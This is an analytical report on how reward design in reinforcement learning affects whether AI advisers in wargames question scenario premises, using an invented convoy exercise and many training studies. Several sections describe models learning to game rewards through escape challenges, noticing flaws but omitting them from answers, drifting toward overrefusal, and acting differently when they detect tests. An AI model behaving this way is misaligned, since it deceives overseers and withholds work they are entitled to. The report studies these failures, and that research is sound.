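# How scoring shapes whether AI strategic advisers challenge the premises of an exercise

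## What are exercise premises, and what does it mean to challenge one?

A wargame is a contest on a map, a table or a computer in which people make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict and then face the consequences. The modern form comes from Prussia, where in the 1820s two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres, and the chief of the general staff introduced them to the army. Businesses, emergency services, universities and aid organisations now run wargames too. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as an activity in which the players' decisions and the course of events shape each other, which separates it from a briefing or a computer model that runs by itself.

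A tabletop exercise is looser than a wargame. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the American doctrine for emergency exercises, describes it as a discussion in which a facilitator presents a scenario, participants work through a list of problems as a group, and organisers look for weak points in existing plans. The boundary is blurry, and *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015), a guide for US Army War College staff, counts the tabletop exercise as one type of wargame. This report uses "exercise" for both.

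An AI model can take part in an exercise as an adviser that reads the scenario and recommends a course of action. The organisers tell it, as they tell human players, to take certain things as given, and some of those things may be wrong. An experienced officer who notices has some sense of when to object and when to carry on. A model relies on habits it learned through scored training, so its response depends a good deal on whether the people who set the scores reward it for accepting what the scenario states or for disputing it.

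### Who fixes the premises, and why

Every exercise has a sponsor, usually a senior officer or official, who wants a question answered and authorises the event. Controllers run the exercise, tell players the results of their moves, enforce the rules and stop anything physically impossible. Players make the decisions. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) follows custom in calling the friendly side Blue, the opponent Red and the control cell White. The paper, produced jointly by the US Naval War College and the research organisation CNA, catalogues the ways professional wargames fail, including bad design and player behaviour that spoils a well-designed game.

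This report uses one invented example throughout. A hostile navy has placed an island state under quarantine and is stopping ships on their way to its harbours. The adviser must say whether to send a supply convoy. The exercise states that a neighbouring ally will open its ports within two days. The decision depends heavily on those ports, because without a friendly port nearby where it can refuel and wait, the convoy may have to turn back or force its way through.

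Each of these statements is a premise, meaning something about the situation, the actors or the allowed options that players must take as given. The most obvious reason designers fix premises is limited time. An exercise may last only an afternoon, and a group that spends it arguing about whether the river would really flood never gets to the evacuation. Players also need a common starting point, and Markley recommends giving them only the minimum they need to know about the initial conditions, in enough detail that they can suspend disbelief. Fixed premises also serve the purpose of the exercise. Under the HSEEP doctrine, planners choose the objectives first and then build a scenario that gives players a chance to show whether they can meet them.

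Shared premises also make an exercise easier to analyze. Markley wants the analysts at the War College to concentrate on why players decided as they did. That is much harder if one player has privately assumed that the ally will open its ports and another that it won't, because their disagreement over the convoy might then be about the ally.

Some premises have less respectable origins. Sponsors may dictate the general scenario. Downes-Martin (2012) complains in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, a talk to fellow wargamers, that sponsors too often want to advocate a preconceived answer. He treats any attempt by such a sponsor to shape the design as a conflict of interest.

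### Facts, assumptions about actors, and limits on options

Premises differ in what it would take to show that they are wrong, and it helps to sort them on that basis.

Some premises are facts about the world. In the convoy exercise, the quarantine is one, and any figure for the size of the hostile fleet would be another. A player can in principle check a premise of this kind against records or the rest of the scenario. Weuve and colleagues print an essay by their co-author Robert Rubel that describes a case where such a premise was wrong. Rubel's staff were using a computer simulation to work out the results of moves in a large game for war college students, and the Blue air commanders kept complaining about the outcomes. After extensive digging, the staff found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. Programmers had entered the figure years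 earlier, before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles arrived. The commanders were right to complain, but they could not have named the faulty figure because it was inside the model and they saw only its effects.

Other premises are assumptions about how actors will behave, such as that the ally will open its ports. Nobody can look this up, because the ally's government has not yet made the choice. An objector can only argue that it is implausible, say because the ally stayed neutral in the last two disputes, or because its parliament would have to vote and cannot meet within two days. Markley uses "assumption" for both suppositions about the present situation and presuppositions about future events. That is probably fine for most planning purposes, but it hides a difference in how an adviser can be scored. A judge can mark a claim about the present against evidence, but can mark a claim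 about someone's future choice only against other people's expectations.

The remaining premises are limits on options. The adviser in the example has to answer "send" or "don't send", and the exercise offers no third course such as negotiating safe passage for food and medicine. Such a limit isn't true or false. Weuve and colleagues call a scenario artificially constrained when it leaves out realistic options "in a way not required by the objectives of the game". They add that an exercise may properly offer only military options, even where the normal first response would be diplomatic, if the sponsor wants to test the military ones. So whether "send or don't send" is a flaw depends on what the sponsor wanted to find out, and an adviser who hasn't been given the objectives can't tell.

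A premise challenge is a claim by the adviser that a stated premise is false, implausible or wrongly restrictive. A judgment made within the premises, such as "Even with the ports open, the convoy is too risky", is not a challenge. Neither is a request for clarification, even a shrewd one such as "Does 'open' cover warships, or only merchant ships?" A harder case is an adviser that plans as though the ports will stay shut and recommends against the convoy without saying why. It has rejected the premise, but a reader sees only an oddly cautious recommendation.

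Some premises are false on purpose. For example, organisers may jump ahead three days because the room is free only until five o'clock. A player who points out that three days have not passed is correct but adds nothing useful. A challenge is warranted when the premise is flawed for the purpose at hand and the reasons offered bear on the flaw. A challenge to a sound premise is a false alarm. A premise is material if finding it false would change the recommendation. The port premise is clearly material to the convoy, but the name of the ally's prime minister almost certainly isn't, so an adviser that corrects it does not help anyone decide about the ships.

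### Fighting the scenario

Wargamers say that players who dispute the premises instead of playing are "fighting the scenario". Under the heading "Don't fight the scenario", NYC Emergency Management's *Tabletop Exercise Toolkit Participant Guide* explains that assumptions and artificialities may be necessary to finish in the time available or to get round logistical limits. It asks players to assume that the scenario is plausible and that events occur as presented. The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *Situation Manual* (2020), a template that American organisers fill in, includes the same assumption without the phrase. Both documents also rank identifying issues below suggesting actions. A player who has read either one will reasonably conclude that the organisers are not looking for doubts about the scenario.

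The New York guide does let participants criticize the scenario after the exercise. Its feedback form asks them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the scenario was plausible and realistic. The rule against fighting the scenario is therefore largely about timing, since an objection that would derail the discussion is welcome once the exercise is over. However, a single rating records little about what was wrong or why.

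Weuve and colleagues approach the same rule through the "lusory attitude", a term they borrow from the game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman. It means players' willingness to accept the limitations of the rules so that the game can exist, much as a theatre audience suspends disbelief. Salen and Zimmerman sort players by how much of this attitude they have. Standard players have it, and dedicated players have it to excess. Unsportsmanlike players keep the written rules but break the unwritten ones to win. Cheats break the written rules too, but they do so secretly, which shows some respect for those rules. Spoil-sports refuse to acknowledge the game at all.

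On this account, an adviser that answers the convoy question with a lecture on why the ally would never open its ports looks like a spoil-sport, which is a little unfair. Salen and Zimmerman's spoil-sport tends to be a nihilist who does not mind destroying the game, whereas someone who objects to one premise may care a great deal about the result. Weuve and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that a player can move from one type to another during a game and that players who feel their choices make no difference start to behave much like bored ones. They also suspect that when players push back because a game does not fit their preconceptions, the staff and the players have often failed to communicate. Rubel hopes that deliberate sabotage is rare to non-existent among military players.

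Well-meant interference can damage a game. Downes-Martin describes watching a retired three-star officer who led a player cell redesign a game during play, which seriously damaged the results for its sponsor, a serving four-star officer. He grants that such an idea might have been good at the design stage, but objects that nobody can work out the side effects of a change once the game is running. He advises the director to recruit senior players early, adopt their good ideas then, and hold them to the design afterwards. If a player insists on a change during play, he says the director should stop the game, call in the sponsor, and document the change and its likely effects in the report.

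But the pathologies paper also describes games in which players are right to fight the scenario. Besides the artificially constrained scenario, Weuve and colleagues list the game with a pre-ordained outcome, where a player who tries to win breaks the exercise because its designers built it to support one result. They also list undocumented hand-waving by controllers, who may allow unrealistic play or prevent realistic play without leaving a record for the analysts. In games like these the lusory attitude makes things worse, because players who go along with a bad premise let it reach the final report.

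The UK Ministry of Defence describes a wargame that FMC Corporation, which made armoured vehicles, commissioned to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players could not reach a deal and came to think that a different merger would serve the company better. The head of FMC repeatedly told them to think again, but they got the same result each time they replayed the game with different base assumptions. When he asked why nobody had told him the idea was so dumb, an employee replied that it had been the boss's own idea. The game could expose the mistake because the players had to bring about the merger themselves. If the organisers had written "the merger goes through" into the scenario, a disciplined team would have spent its time planning the integration.

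The best-known dispute over what controllers may impose concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, in which the US Joint Forces Command combined a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise to try out three new operating concepts. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) gives the critics' account, and Anderson was on the red team. The red team sank the American fleet, which was playing Blue. The controllers restored the fleet more than once, each time taking capabilities away from Red until Blue could hold its own. They said the live exercises had to continue, and they promised Red that the analysis would cover the earlier runs. According to Anderson and Dilegge, it never did, and the command's deputy commander then claimed that the event had validated the concepts. This led the red team's leader, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, to go public. Even on this one-sided account,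 the premise that the fleet was afloat again was defensible for people with real units waiting to train, but it was a bad premise for testing whether the concepts worked. The trouble came from using one event for both purposes and then leaving the runs in which Red had sunk the fleet out of the analysis.

Most of this evidence is practitioners' testimony. Weuve and colleagues began by recalling failures in games they knew, and they say their approach is not, strictly speaking, scientific. Downes-Martin is one of their co-authors, so his talk is hardly independent evidence. These sources contain no counts of how often players fight sound scenarios or accept flawed ones without challenge. The testimony does support the claims that both happen and that experienced people regard both as failures.

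### Reward, and the judge who stands in for the answer

Human players learn the rule about scenarios from briefings and from their colleagues' facial expressions. An AI adviser can read the same briefing, but how it acts on it depends heavily on its training. An important part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives an exercise, writes a recommendation and gets a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numerical settings to make output like the high-scoring recommendations slightly more probable and output like the low-scoring ones slightly less probable. After many rounds, the model tends to produce whatever earned high scores, which is not necessarily good advice.

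Weuve and colleagues describe a human parallel. A naval officer was playing a computerised training game that moved in two-minute turns until missiles were in the air, then switched to thirty-second turns. He kept his radars off until the turns got shorter, which told him that missiles were on their way, then switched the radars on and shot the missiles down. He broke no rule, but what he had learned about the program would have been worthless at sea. Reinforcement learning can find tricks like this without any wish to win, because they raise the score.

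A program can easily score a model's answer to a school mathematics problem by comparing it with the known answer, but the convoy decision has no known answer. If the adviser recommends holding the ships back and the players agree, nobody sees what the convoy would have met. Running the exercise again and sending the convoy would not settle the question. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that wargames are not reproducible, because players choose differently from the same starting position and chance also affects the result. One run can show that an outcome is plausible, but not that it is probable. Even the outcome of the option the players did choose is often a matter of opinion. Markley reports that the most common way to settle results at the US Army War College is "free" adjudication, in which an umpire decides by professional judgment.

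Repeating the exercise many times would reduce the effects of chance and the players' moods, but it would not test the premises. In every run the controllers will open the ally's ports on the second day because the scenario requires it, and the convoy will refuel there, however unlikely that would be in reality. An adviser trained on the results could play thousands of these games without ever encountering evidence that the port premise was wrong.

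With no known answer to check against, a judge has to score the adviser's output. The judge is a person or another AI model, and the score reflects how well the output reasons, how well it fits the situation, or whatever else the instructions ask for. The judge may know no more than the adviser about the ally's ports, and two competent judges may well disagree. But a judge can reliably follow an instruction about how to treat the premises. The easiest instruction to write tells the judge to assume that the scenario is plausible, as human players are already told to do, and to score the in-premise answer, which is the recommendation that takes every stated premise as true.

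## What does an adviser learn when accepting the premises is rewarded?

Suppose the judge in the convoy exercise follows the easy instruction and scores only the in-premise answer. Training on those scores is answer-only training: reinforcement learning that rewards only correct or approved answers to questions that the trainers assume are well posed. This training doesn't forbid the adviser to challenge the port premise, but it never rewards a challenge, and training tends to remove behaviour that is never rewarded.

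### How challenges drop out

In a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the adviser writes several responses to the same exercise. For example, six of eight responses might be convoy plans that use the ally's ports, while the other two say only that the ally is unlikely to open its ports within two days. The judge gives each plan 1 and each challenge 0, because the exercise asked for a decision about the convoy. The group's average is 0.75, so each plan scores 0.25 above average and each challenge 0.75 below. The training algorithm then makes responses like the plans more likely and responses like the challenges less likely.

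After enough rounds, perhaps one response in a hundred challenges the premises, so most groups of eight responses contain only plans. The judge still rates some plans above others, so the adviser keeps getting better at planning convoys. But the algorithm can't reinforce or discourage challenges in a group that has none.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how strong this effect is when a model chooses between two verdicts. The expected push from a group of n responses is

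(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (the difference between the two verdicts' average rewards),

where h is the probability of one of the verdicts. If h is the probability of a challenge, the push at 1 per cent is about a nineteenth of the push at 25 per cent. That also works against organisers who change their minds later. If they start paying more for challenges than for plans, the push reverses direction, but it starts out tiny, and with eight responses to a group only about one group in thirteen contains a challenge to reward.

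Experiments with related behaviour fit this account. *Mem-π* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that learns when to generate something and when to abstain. When the probability of abstaining started at about 50 per cent, the rate settled within roughly 100 training steps. When it started near zero, the rate rose slowly to about 21 per cent and never reached the level of the version that started at 50 per cent. *Abstain-R1* (2026) first trains a model on worked examples, with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and then uses reinforcement learning with five sampled responses per question. A model already trained on examples of abstaining will presumably produce some abstentions for the reward to act on.

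Bottman and Oblomkov also trained small models on logic puzzles and on spotting bugs in programs. One verdict always earned a reward b, because nobody checked it, while the other earned a reward r only if a checker accepted the evidence for it. To a first approximation, a training step made the model more honest only when its success rate at producing evidence, multiplied by r/b, was greater than 1 plus a correction for the cases where the unchecked verdict was right. If a judge gives no reward for challenges, r is zero and the condition fails, however good the adviser's reasons are.

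Their results also suggest that early habits matter. On the harder logic puzzles, at a ratio just below the threshold, three runs fell to between 4 and 15 per cent honest verdicts and were still at 47 per cent or less after 160 steps. Three other runs first rewarded honest verdicts well, then moved to the same low ratio, and stayed at 67 per cent or more. The initial period of higher reward also improved the model's evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

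The simple picture leaves out an adviser that writes a full convoy plan and adds a sentence doubting the ports. If the judge ignores that sentence, it doesn't affect the score, and training doesn't directly discourage it. If the judge marks it down as hedging or as a departure from the question, it will disappear much as the bare challenges did. Whether the sentence survives therefore depends largely on whether the scoring instructions merely give no credit for objections or let the judge treat them as faults.

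### The Hallucination Tax experiments

The most direct evidence on answer-only training comes from mathematics. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) measured how often four openly available models refused unanswerable questions before and after such training. The "tax" is that models invent answers where they once declined to give any. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions, while Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had not.

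The training set was DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems with known answers. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0. Under that rule, even a wild guess earns slightly more on average than "I don't know", because it may be right. The training algorithm predates GRPO and does not compare responses within a group, but it too can reinforce only responses the model produces.

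To test refusal, Song and colleagues built a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) by having OpenAI's o3-mini make problems from the same collection unanswerable. It could delete a key fact or make it vague, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question altogether. In one SUM problem, someone writes a run of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver is given the average of the rest. The original problem gave the start of the run, but this version leaves it out, so nobody can work out which number is missing. A model with the standard training assumed there were eighteen numbers and answered 37.

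The researchers tested the models on 246 human-verified SUM problems, 600 unanswerable word problems from a human-labelled set called UMWP, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware. After training, every model refused less often on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30 per cent of the UMWP problems to refusing 8 per cent. Song and colleagues report that the largest reductions exceeded 80 per cent.

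The standard training set contained no deliberately unanswerable problems, so the models were never rewarded for answering one, yet they still lost the habit of refusing. They also lost it on factual questions, although all the training was in mathematics.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with SUM problems, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table gives refusal rates in per cent after standard training and after training with this mixture.

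| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 |

This is a big change for the three larger models, and their accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by only 1 to 5 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 90 to 85 per cent on grade-school problems. The drops reached 8 points on one competition set, but it has only 40 problems. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. With half the training set unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55 to 45 per cent. Later researchers have still used shares above 10 per cent, and in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) about 30 per cent of the training questions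 lack a premise.

The 10 per cent mixture hardly changed the smallest model's behaviour, but at 30 per cent its refusal rate jumped to about 90 per cent while its accuracy on answerable problems held up. The model could therefore learn to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. A plausible explanation is that at 10 per cent it refused too rarely, on too few problems, for the reward to have much effect, though Song and colleagues did not test this.

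The 99 per cent on SelfAware may be less impressive than it looks. All five answerable test sets were mathematical, so a model that had started refusing every factual question would have scored 100 per cent on SelfAware and lost nothing elsewhere. Models can learn to refuse too much, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows one drifting towards refusing everything.

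The experiment shows that mixing a small share of unanswerable problems into training from the start, when the models still sometimes refused, can keep them from losing that behavior. It doesn't show whether the same share would restore refusal in a model that had already stopped refusing. That would probably be harder, because such a model would produce few refusals for training to reward.

### Noticing a flaw and reporting it

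An adviser that submits a convoy plan without mentioning the problem with the ports may have missed it, or may have noticed it and relied on the ports anyway. The sponsor gets the same plan in both cases, but the remedies differ. An adviser that missed the problem needs to know more about the ally or get better at checking. If it noticed the problem and didn't mention it, it already had the knowledge, and the scoring is more likely to be at fault.

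Reasoning models write out their working before giving a final answer, so researchers can compare the two. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from 582 grade-school problems and had GPT-4o check each step of the models' working for doubt that the problem was solvable. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5 per cent of cases, on average at about the second step, but pointed out the missing number and withheld a definite answer in only 16.5 per cent. The figures for QwQ-32B were 99.6 and 0.2 per cent.

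Those gaps are very large, but they probably overstate how much the models understood. One sentence expressing doubt anywhere in the working counted as suspicion, and these models write very long working full of "wait" and "maybe". The suspicion rates also cover only flawed problems, so they don't show how often the same models doubt sound ones.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing real recognition. Five reasoning models were tested on SUM problems with a prompt that told them to add no assumptions and to say "I don't know" if information was missing, but they abstained on only 17 to 54 per cent of the unanswerable problems. When the researchers interrupted failed attempts partway through and asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, a high proportion gave a correct explanation. Because the request revealed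 that the problem was flawed, this result mainly shows that the models could find the flaw once told it was there.

Liu and colleagues' other test avoids this difficulty. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the models' internal activity whether a problem was answerable. By the end of the models' working, most of the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time. The probes had to separate flawed problems from sound ones, so a general tendency to doubt everything would not have helped them. Information about whether a problem was answerable was therefore present in the model, although a probe cannot show whether the model was using it.

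Asking models to check for errors can make them report flaws they would otherwise leave unmentioned. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, gave 15 models mathematics problems containing contradictions or faulty steps, with and without an instruction to check for errors. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the flaw in 4.0 per cent of cases without the instruction and 74.2 per cent with it. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate without the instruction, 40.5 per cent, and rose to 68.8 per cent with it. These figures alone don't show whether a model never looked for errors or found them and didn't mention them. The paper does include one clear case of a model finding an error and not reporting it. A problem says that a girl used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn and also that she used 182 yards, which is half. DeepSeek-R1 went over the contradiction repeatedly in its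 working, decided to ignore the fraction, and gave the user a total without mentioning the conflict.

Something similar happens outside mathematics. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of cases from fields such as history, economics and medicine, many of which invite a faulty conclusion about cause and effect. In one, golfers who use a certain ball score better, but they are also more experienced. On 1,000 such cases, five models named the flaw 77 to 91 per cent of the time, but in about half of all the cases a model named the flaw and then gave a verdict that ignored it. A reader of those responses can at least see the doubt. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models acknowledge hints in their prompts, found that they often did so in their working but not in their answers. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the working and 28.6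 per cent of the answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a related gap in strategic games, where models fail to turn accurate beliefs about the situation into good moves.

Fan and colleagues suspect that training that rewards only accuracy and format causes this silence, and Li and colleagues suggest that training objectives favour complete answers over criticism of the question. Neither group tested this by training the same model with and without such rewards. Fan and colleagues did show that the habit can spread by imitation. After they trained an ordinary model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it abstained less often on a different set of flawed problems.

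The best causal evidence probably comes from Bottman and Oblomkov, because they observed a model's honesty collapse during reinforcement learning. On the easier logic puzzles, a probe fitted before training could still recover the correct verdict from the model's internal activity after the model had stopped giving that verdict. The study covers only one small model on one artificial task, but in that case the reward changed what the model reported while leaving much of what it represented intact.

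### From missing numbers to doubtful ports

In the convoy exercise, this sort of training would tend to produce a polished plan, with a sailing date, an estimate of how much fuel each ship will have left on reaching the ally, and a schedule for rotating the escorts while the merchant ships wait in harbour. The judge likes the detail, and nearly all of it depends on the ports being open. A plan that relied on them less, perhaps by including a tanker in case they stayed shut, would be slower and more expensive and would probably score lower. Training would then teach the adviser to build more on the premise as well as to stop questioning it.

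Suppose the ally's parliament has to approve opening the harbour and cannot meet for a week. The adviser may have noted this in its reasoning and then dropped it. The final plan doesn't mention it, so if officers later adapt the plan for a real quarantine, the ships arrive low on fuel and find the harbour closed.

The mathematical results support this explanation only in part. Most unanswerable problems lack something, so the solver gets stuck or has to invent a number. The port premise, by contrast, supplies exactly what the planner needs. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested the effect of this difference by adding unsupported statements to grade-school word problems. Some were useless, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", and others supplied a missing figure, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". Across four models, the share of responses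 saying that the question could not be answered was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the statement was usable. One model replied to the Ohio version that the problem contained no financial information, but when given the invented price, it calculated $42 without comment.

Refusal rates on SUM may be a poor guide to how often an adviser would question a convenient premise, and if anything they seem likely to be too high. An AI judge might miss such a premise too. When Madiraju asked models whether the answer in a worked solution followed, even the strictest model rejected only 29 per cent of the solutions that contained an invented fact.

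What counts as a flaw is also much less settled in strategy than in mathematics. Although a mathematician can in principle prove that a problem has no unique answer, nobody can prove that an ally will keep its ports shut. A well-informed judge might put the chance of that at 30 per cent. Even in mathematics the labels were hard to settle. Two of the researchers behind SUM reviewed samples of the altered problems and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Experts on the ally's politics would probably agree even less, so anyone who wanted to copy the 10 per cent mixture would struggle to decide which exercises belonged in it.

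The model in these experiments also has to either answer with a number or refuse by writing "I don't know", and it can earn the reward for only one of them. A strategic adviser can recommend sending the convoy and question the premise about the ports in the same response. This makes the strategic case more hopeful, because the organisers can still get their answer when the adviser challenges a premise.

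Other differences suggest that the problem could be worse for advisers. The mathematics prompts invited the models to admit ignorance, whereas exercise instructions ask players to assume that the scenario is plausible, so advisers would probably challenge premises less often even before training. The standard training in the Hallucination Tax experiments also never deliberately rewarded a model for answering a flawed question, but an adviser that trains on hundreds of exercises will meet some flawed premises and earn rewards for building on them. That pressure is more direct than the one Song and colleagues studied, although none of these experiments measures how much more damage it does.

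Most of these results come from small models or from systems released in 2025 or earlier. The exact rates could be quite different in a current model, even if the arithmetic of sampling stays the same.

### The case for rewarding acceptance

Organisers who reward advisers for accepting the premises have good reasons. An exercise tests decisions under stipulated conditions, so "If the ports open within two days, send the convoy" can be excellent advice even if the ports stay shut. The sponsor may want exactly that conditional judgment, because it helps the government decide whether to press its ally hard to open the ports. If the convoy would be too risky even with the ports open, the government doesn't need to ask for the favour.

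An adviser that refuses to play produces nothing for the analysts to use. One that replaces the premise with a more realistic one without saying so may be worse, because its recommendation appears to answer the sponsor's question but answers a different one. The organisers also lose the ability to compare results, which depends on shared premises.

Many useful exercises depend on unlikely events. A sponsor may want to rehearse losing every satellite link or being suddenly abandoned by an ally because the staff consider such events improbable and have never planned for them. If the judge rewarded the adviser for pointing out unlikely premises, the adviser would be least helpful in those exercises.

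Accepting someone else's stated premise is also normal reasoning. Madiraju calls the $42 answer a legitimate conditional reading of the question and cites the philosopher David Lewis on how speakers ordinarily accommodate each other's assumptions. No model in the main experiment was told to reject the user's premises, so their answers did not fail any task they had been given. The same defence applies to an adviser that follows the exercise instructions.

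The defence is weaker if advisers that learn to accept premises in exercises also accept them elsewhere. In a real crisis, the claim that the ports will open might come from a search result or another AI system. Neither has a sponsor's right to stipulate anything, but the claim would look much like an exercise premise. Madiraju raises this worry about models in general. The Hallucination Tax results give it some support, since training on mathematics alone also made models less willing to refuse factual questions.

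Organisers who reward acceptance may well still be able to get criticism by asking for it, as the jump from 4 to 74 per cent for o4-mini suggests. But Li and colleagues tested general-purpose models, and an adviser rewarded over thousands of rounds for building on whatever the scenario stated might offer less criticism when asked.

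## What does an adviser learn when rejecting the premises is rewarded?

Organisers could discourage an adviser from building on every premise by rewarding it for objecting. The simplest rule gives a fixed credit, perhaps half of what a good answer earns, to any response that challenges a premise instead of answering. The rule is easy to apply because the judge never has to decide whether the ally would open its ports, but a warranted challenge earns no more than one used as an excuse not to answer.

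### When a challenge pays better than an answer

Suppose a good answer earns 1, a bad answer earns 0 and any challenge earns a credit c. An adviser that answers well with probability p earns p on average by answering and c by challenging, so it gains by challenging whenever

c > p.

Suppose c = 0.5, so that objecting to something in the scenario earns 0.5. If the judge would approve 80 per cent of the adviser's convoy plans, answering earns 0.8 on average and the adviser should answer. If hostile submarines are added and the judge would approve only 30 per cent of the plans, answering earns 0.3 on average, and objecting earns more. This report calls such a challenge an escape, because the adviser gains by avoiding a hard question.

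Whether the ally will open its ports does not affect either result. An adviser that learned this rule would keep quiet about a false port premise in the easy exercise and dispute a true one in the hard exercise. It would sometimes dispute a false premise, but only by luck.

Researchers who study abstention use the same arithmetic on purpose. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a fixed reward to any response that ends in abstention and uses the size of that reward to control how often the model abstains. This is sensible when abstaining means "I would probably get this wrong". It becomes a problem when an adviser expresses the same lack of confidence by writing "your premise is wrong" and a judge rewards it.

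Organisers can also create an escape without meaning to, because penalising bad recommendations may make objecting more attractive. A common scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being correct, p, is above λ/(1 + λ), a threshold that dates back to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. If we add λ to all three scores and divide by 1 + λ, a correct answer still scores 1, an error scores 0 and abstaining earns a fixed credit of λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 is therefore equivalent to a credit of 0.5, and a penalty of 10 to about 0.91. *TIAR* (2026) notes that a penalty of 1 fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are.

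The judge doesn't have to accept every challenge. If it accepts one with probability q and deducts d for each one it rejects, the adviser gains by challenging when

qc − (1 − q)d > p.

With c and d both at 0.5, a judge that accepts 90 per cent of challenges makes them worth 0.40 on average, so the adviser still avoids the submarine exercise. If the judge accepts only half, challenges are worth nothing on average, but if it is equally sceptical of all challenges, the adviser has no reason to raise warranted ones either. The penalty helps most when the judge can tell good challenges from bad. If it accepts 90 per cent of warranted challenges and 20 per cent of false alarms, a warranted challenge is worth 0.40 on average and a false alarm is worth −0.30.

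An adviser doesn't need to work this out, because training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Simply telling a model the scores seems to do very little. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and could abstain without penalty. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time, though they got more than 10 per cent of their answers wrong.

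### Why "this is unrealistic" works so well

Every scenario simplifies reality, as organisers themselves admit, so an adviser can write in almost any exercise that "real governments would not behave this neatly" and be at least partly right. A judge who asks only whether the objection is true will accept it even when the premises are good enough for the exercise's purpose. A penalty for rejected challenges then has little effect, because the judge rarely rejects this objection.

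The objection also takes little effort, because the adviser can make it without knowing anything about the ally or reading past the first paragraph of the scenario. Nobody can check the claim "this is unrealistic" the way a tester can check a reported bug, by running the program on the input that supposedly breaks it.

A generic challenge is probably also easy to learn. A remark about oversimplified actors can earn credit in exercises about a convoy and a flood, while a clever refuelling plan helps only with the convoy, so training reinforces the remark repeatedly. Bottman and Oblomkov measured a similar effect in one of their logic-puzzle models. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one puzzle shifted the model's verdict on the others by almost the same amount whether or not they had the same correct verdict.

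Exercises are also likely to have a low p, since sponsors tend to commission them for decisions they find hard. If competent judges split evenly over whether to send the convoy, even a very good adviser can't expect approval much more than half the time. A credit of 0.6 would lead it to reject the premises of that question while still answering questions with obvious answers.

An adviser might also set the question aside because the scenario looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could tell test prompts from real-use prompts better than chance in all six models studied. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that the cues include testing jargon and unusually formal exchanges, and exercise briefings are formal. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count "this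 seems like an artificial scenario" as a sign that a model suspects a test, but in an exercise the remark is true and the organisers already know it. Such suspicion may not affect an adviser's behaviour much at present. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. But it also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Giving credit for "this is only an exercise" could easily teach an adviser to behave differently in tests too.

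### Models that learned to avoid mistakes by saying less

A model can learn avoidance from its reward even when objecting earns no credit. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, from making things up. For long answers, another AI model split each response into factual claims and checked them against reference documents. The response earned 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise.

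Under that rule, every extra claim adds risk. If a model gets each claim right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a response with 14 claims has a 49 per cent chance of earning the reward, while one with 5 claims has a 77 per cent chance. Wang and colleagues tried to counter this by deducting up to 0.2 from responses that contained little information, but that deduction is small compared with a possible gain of 1.

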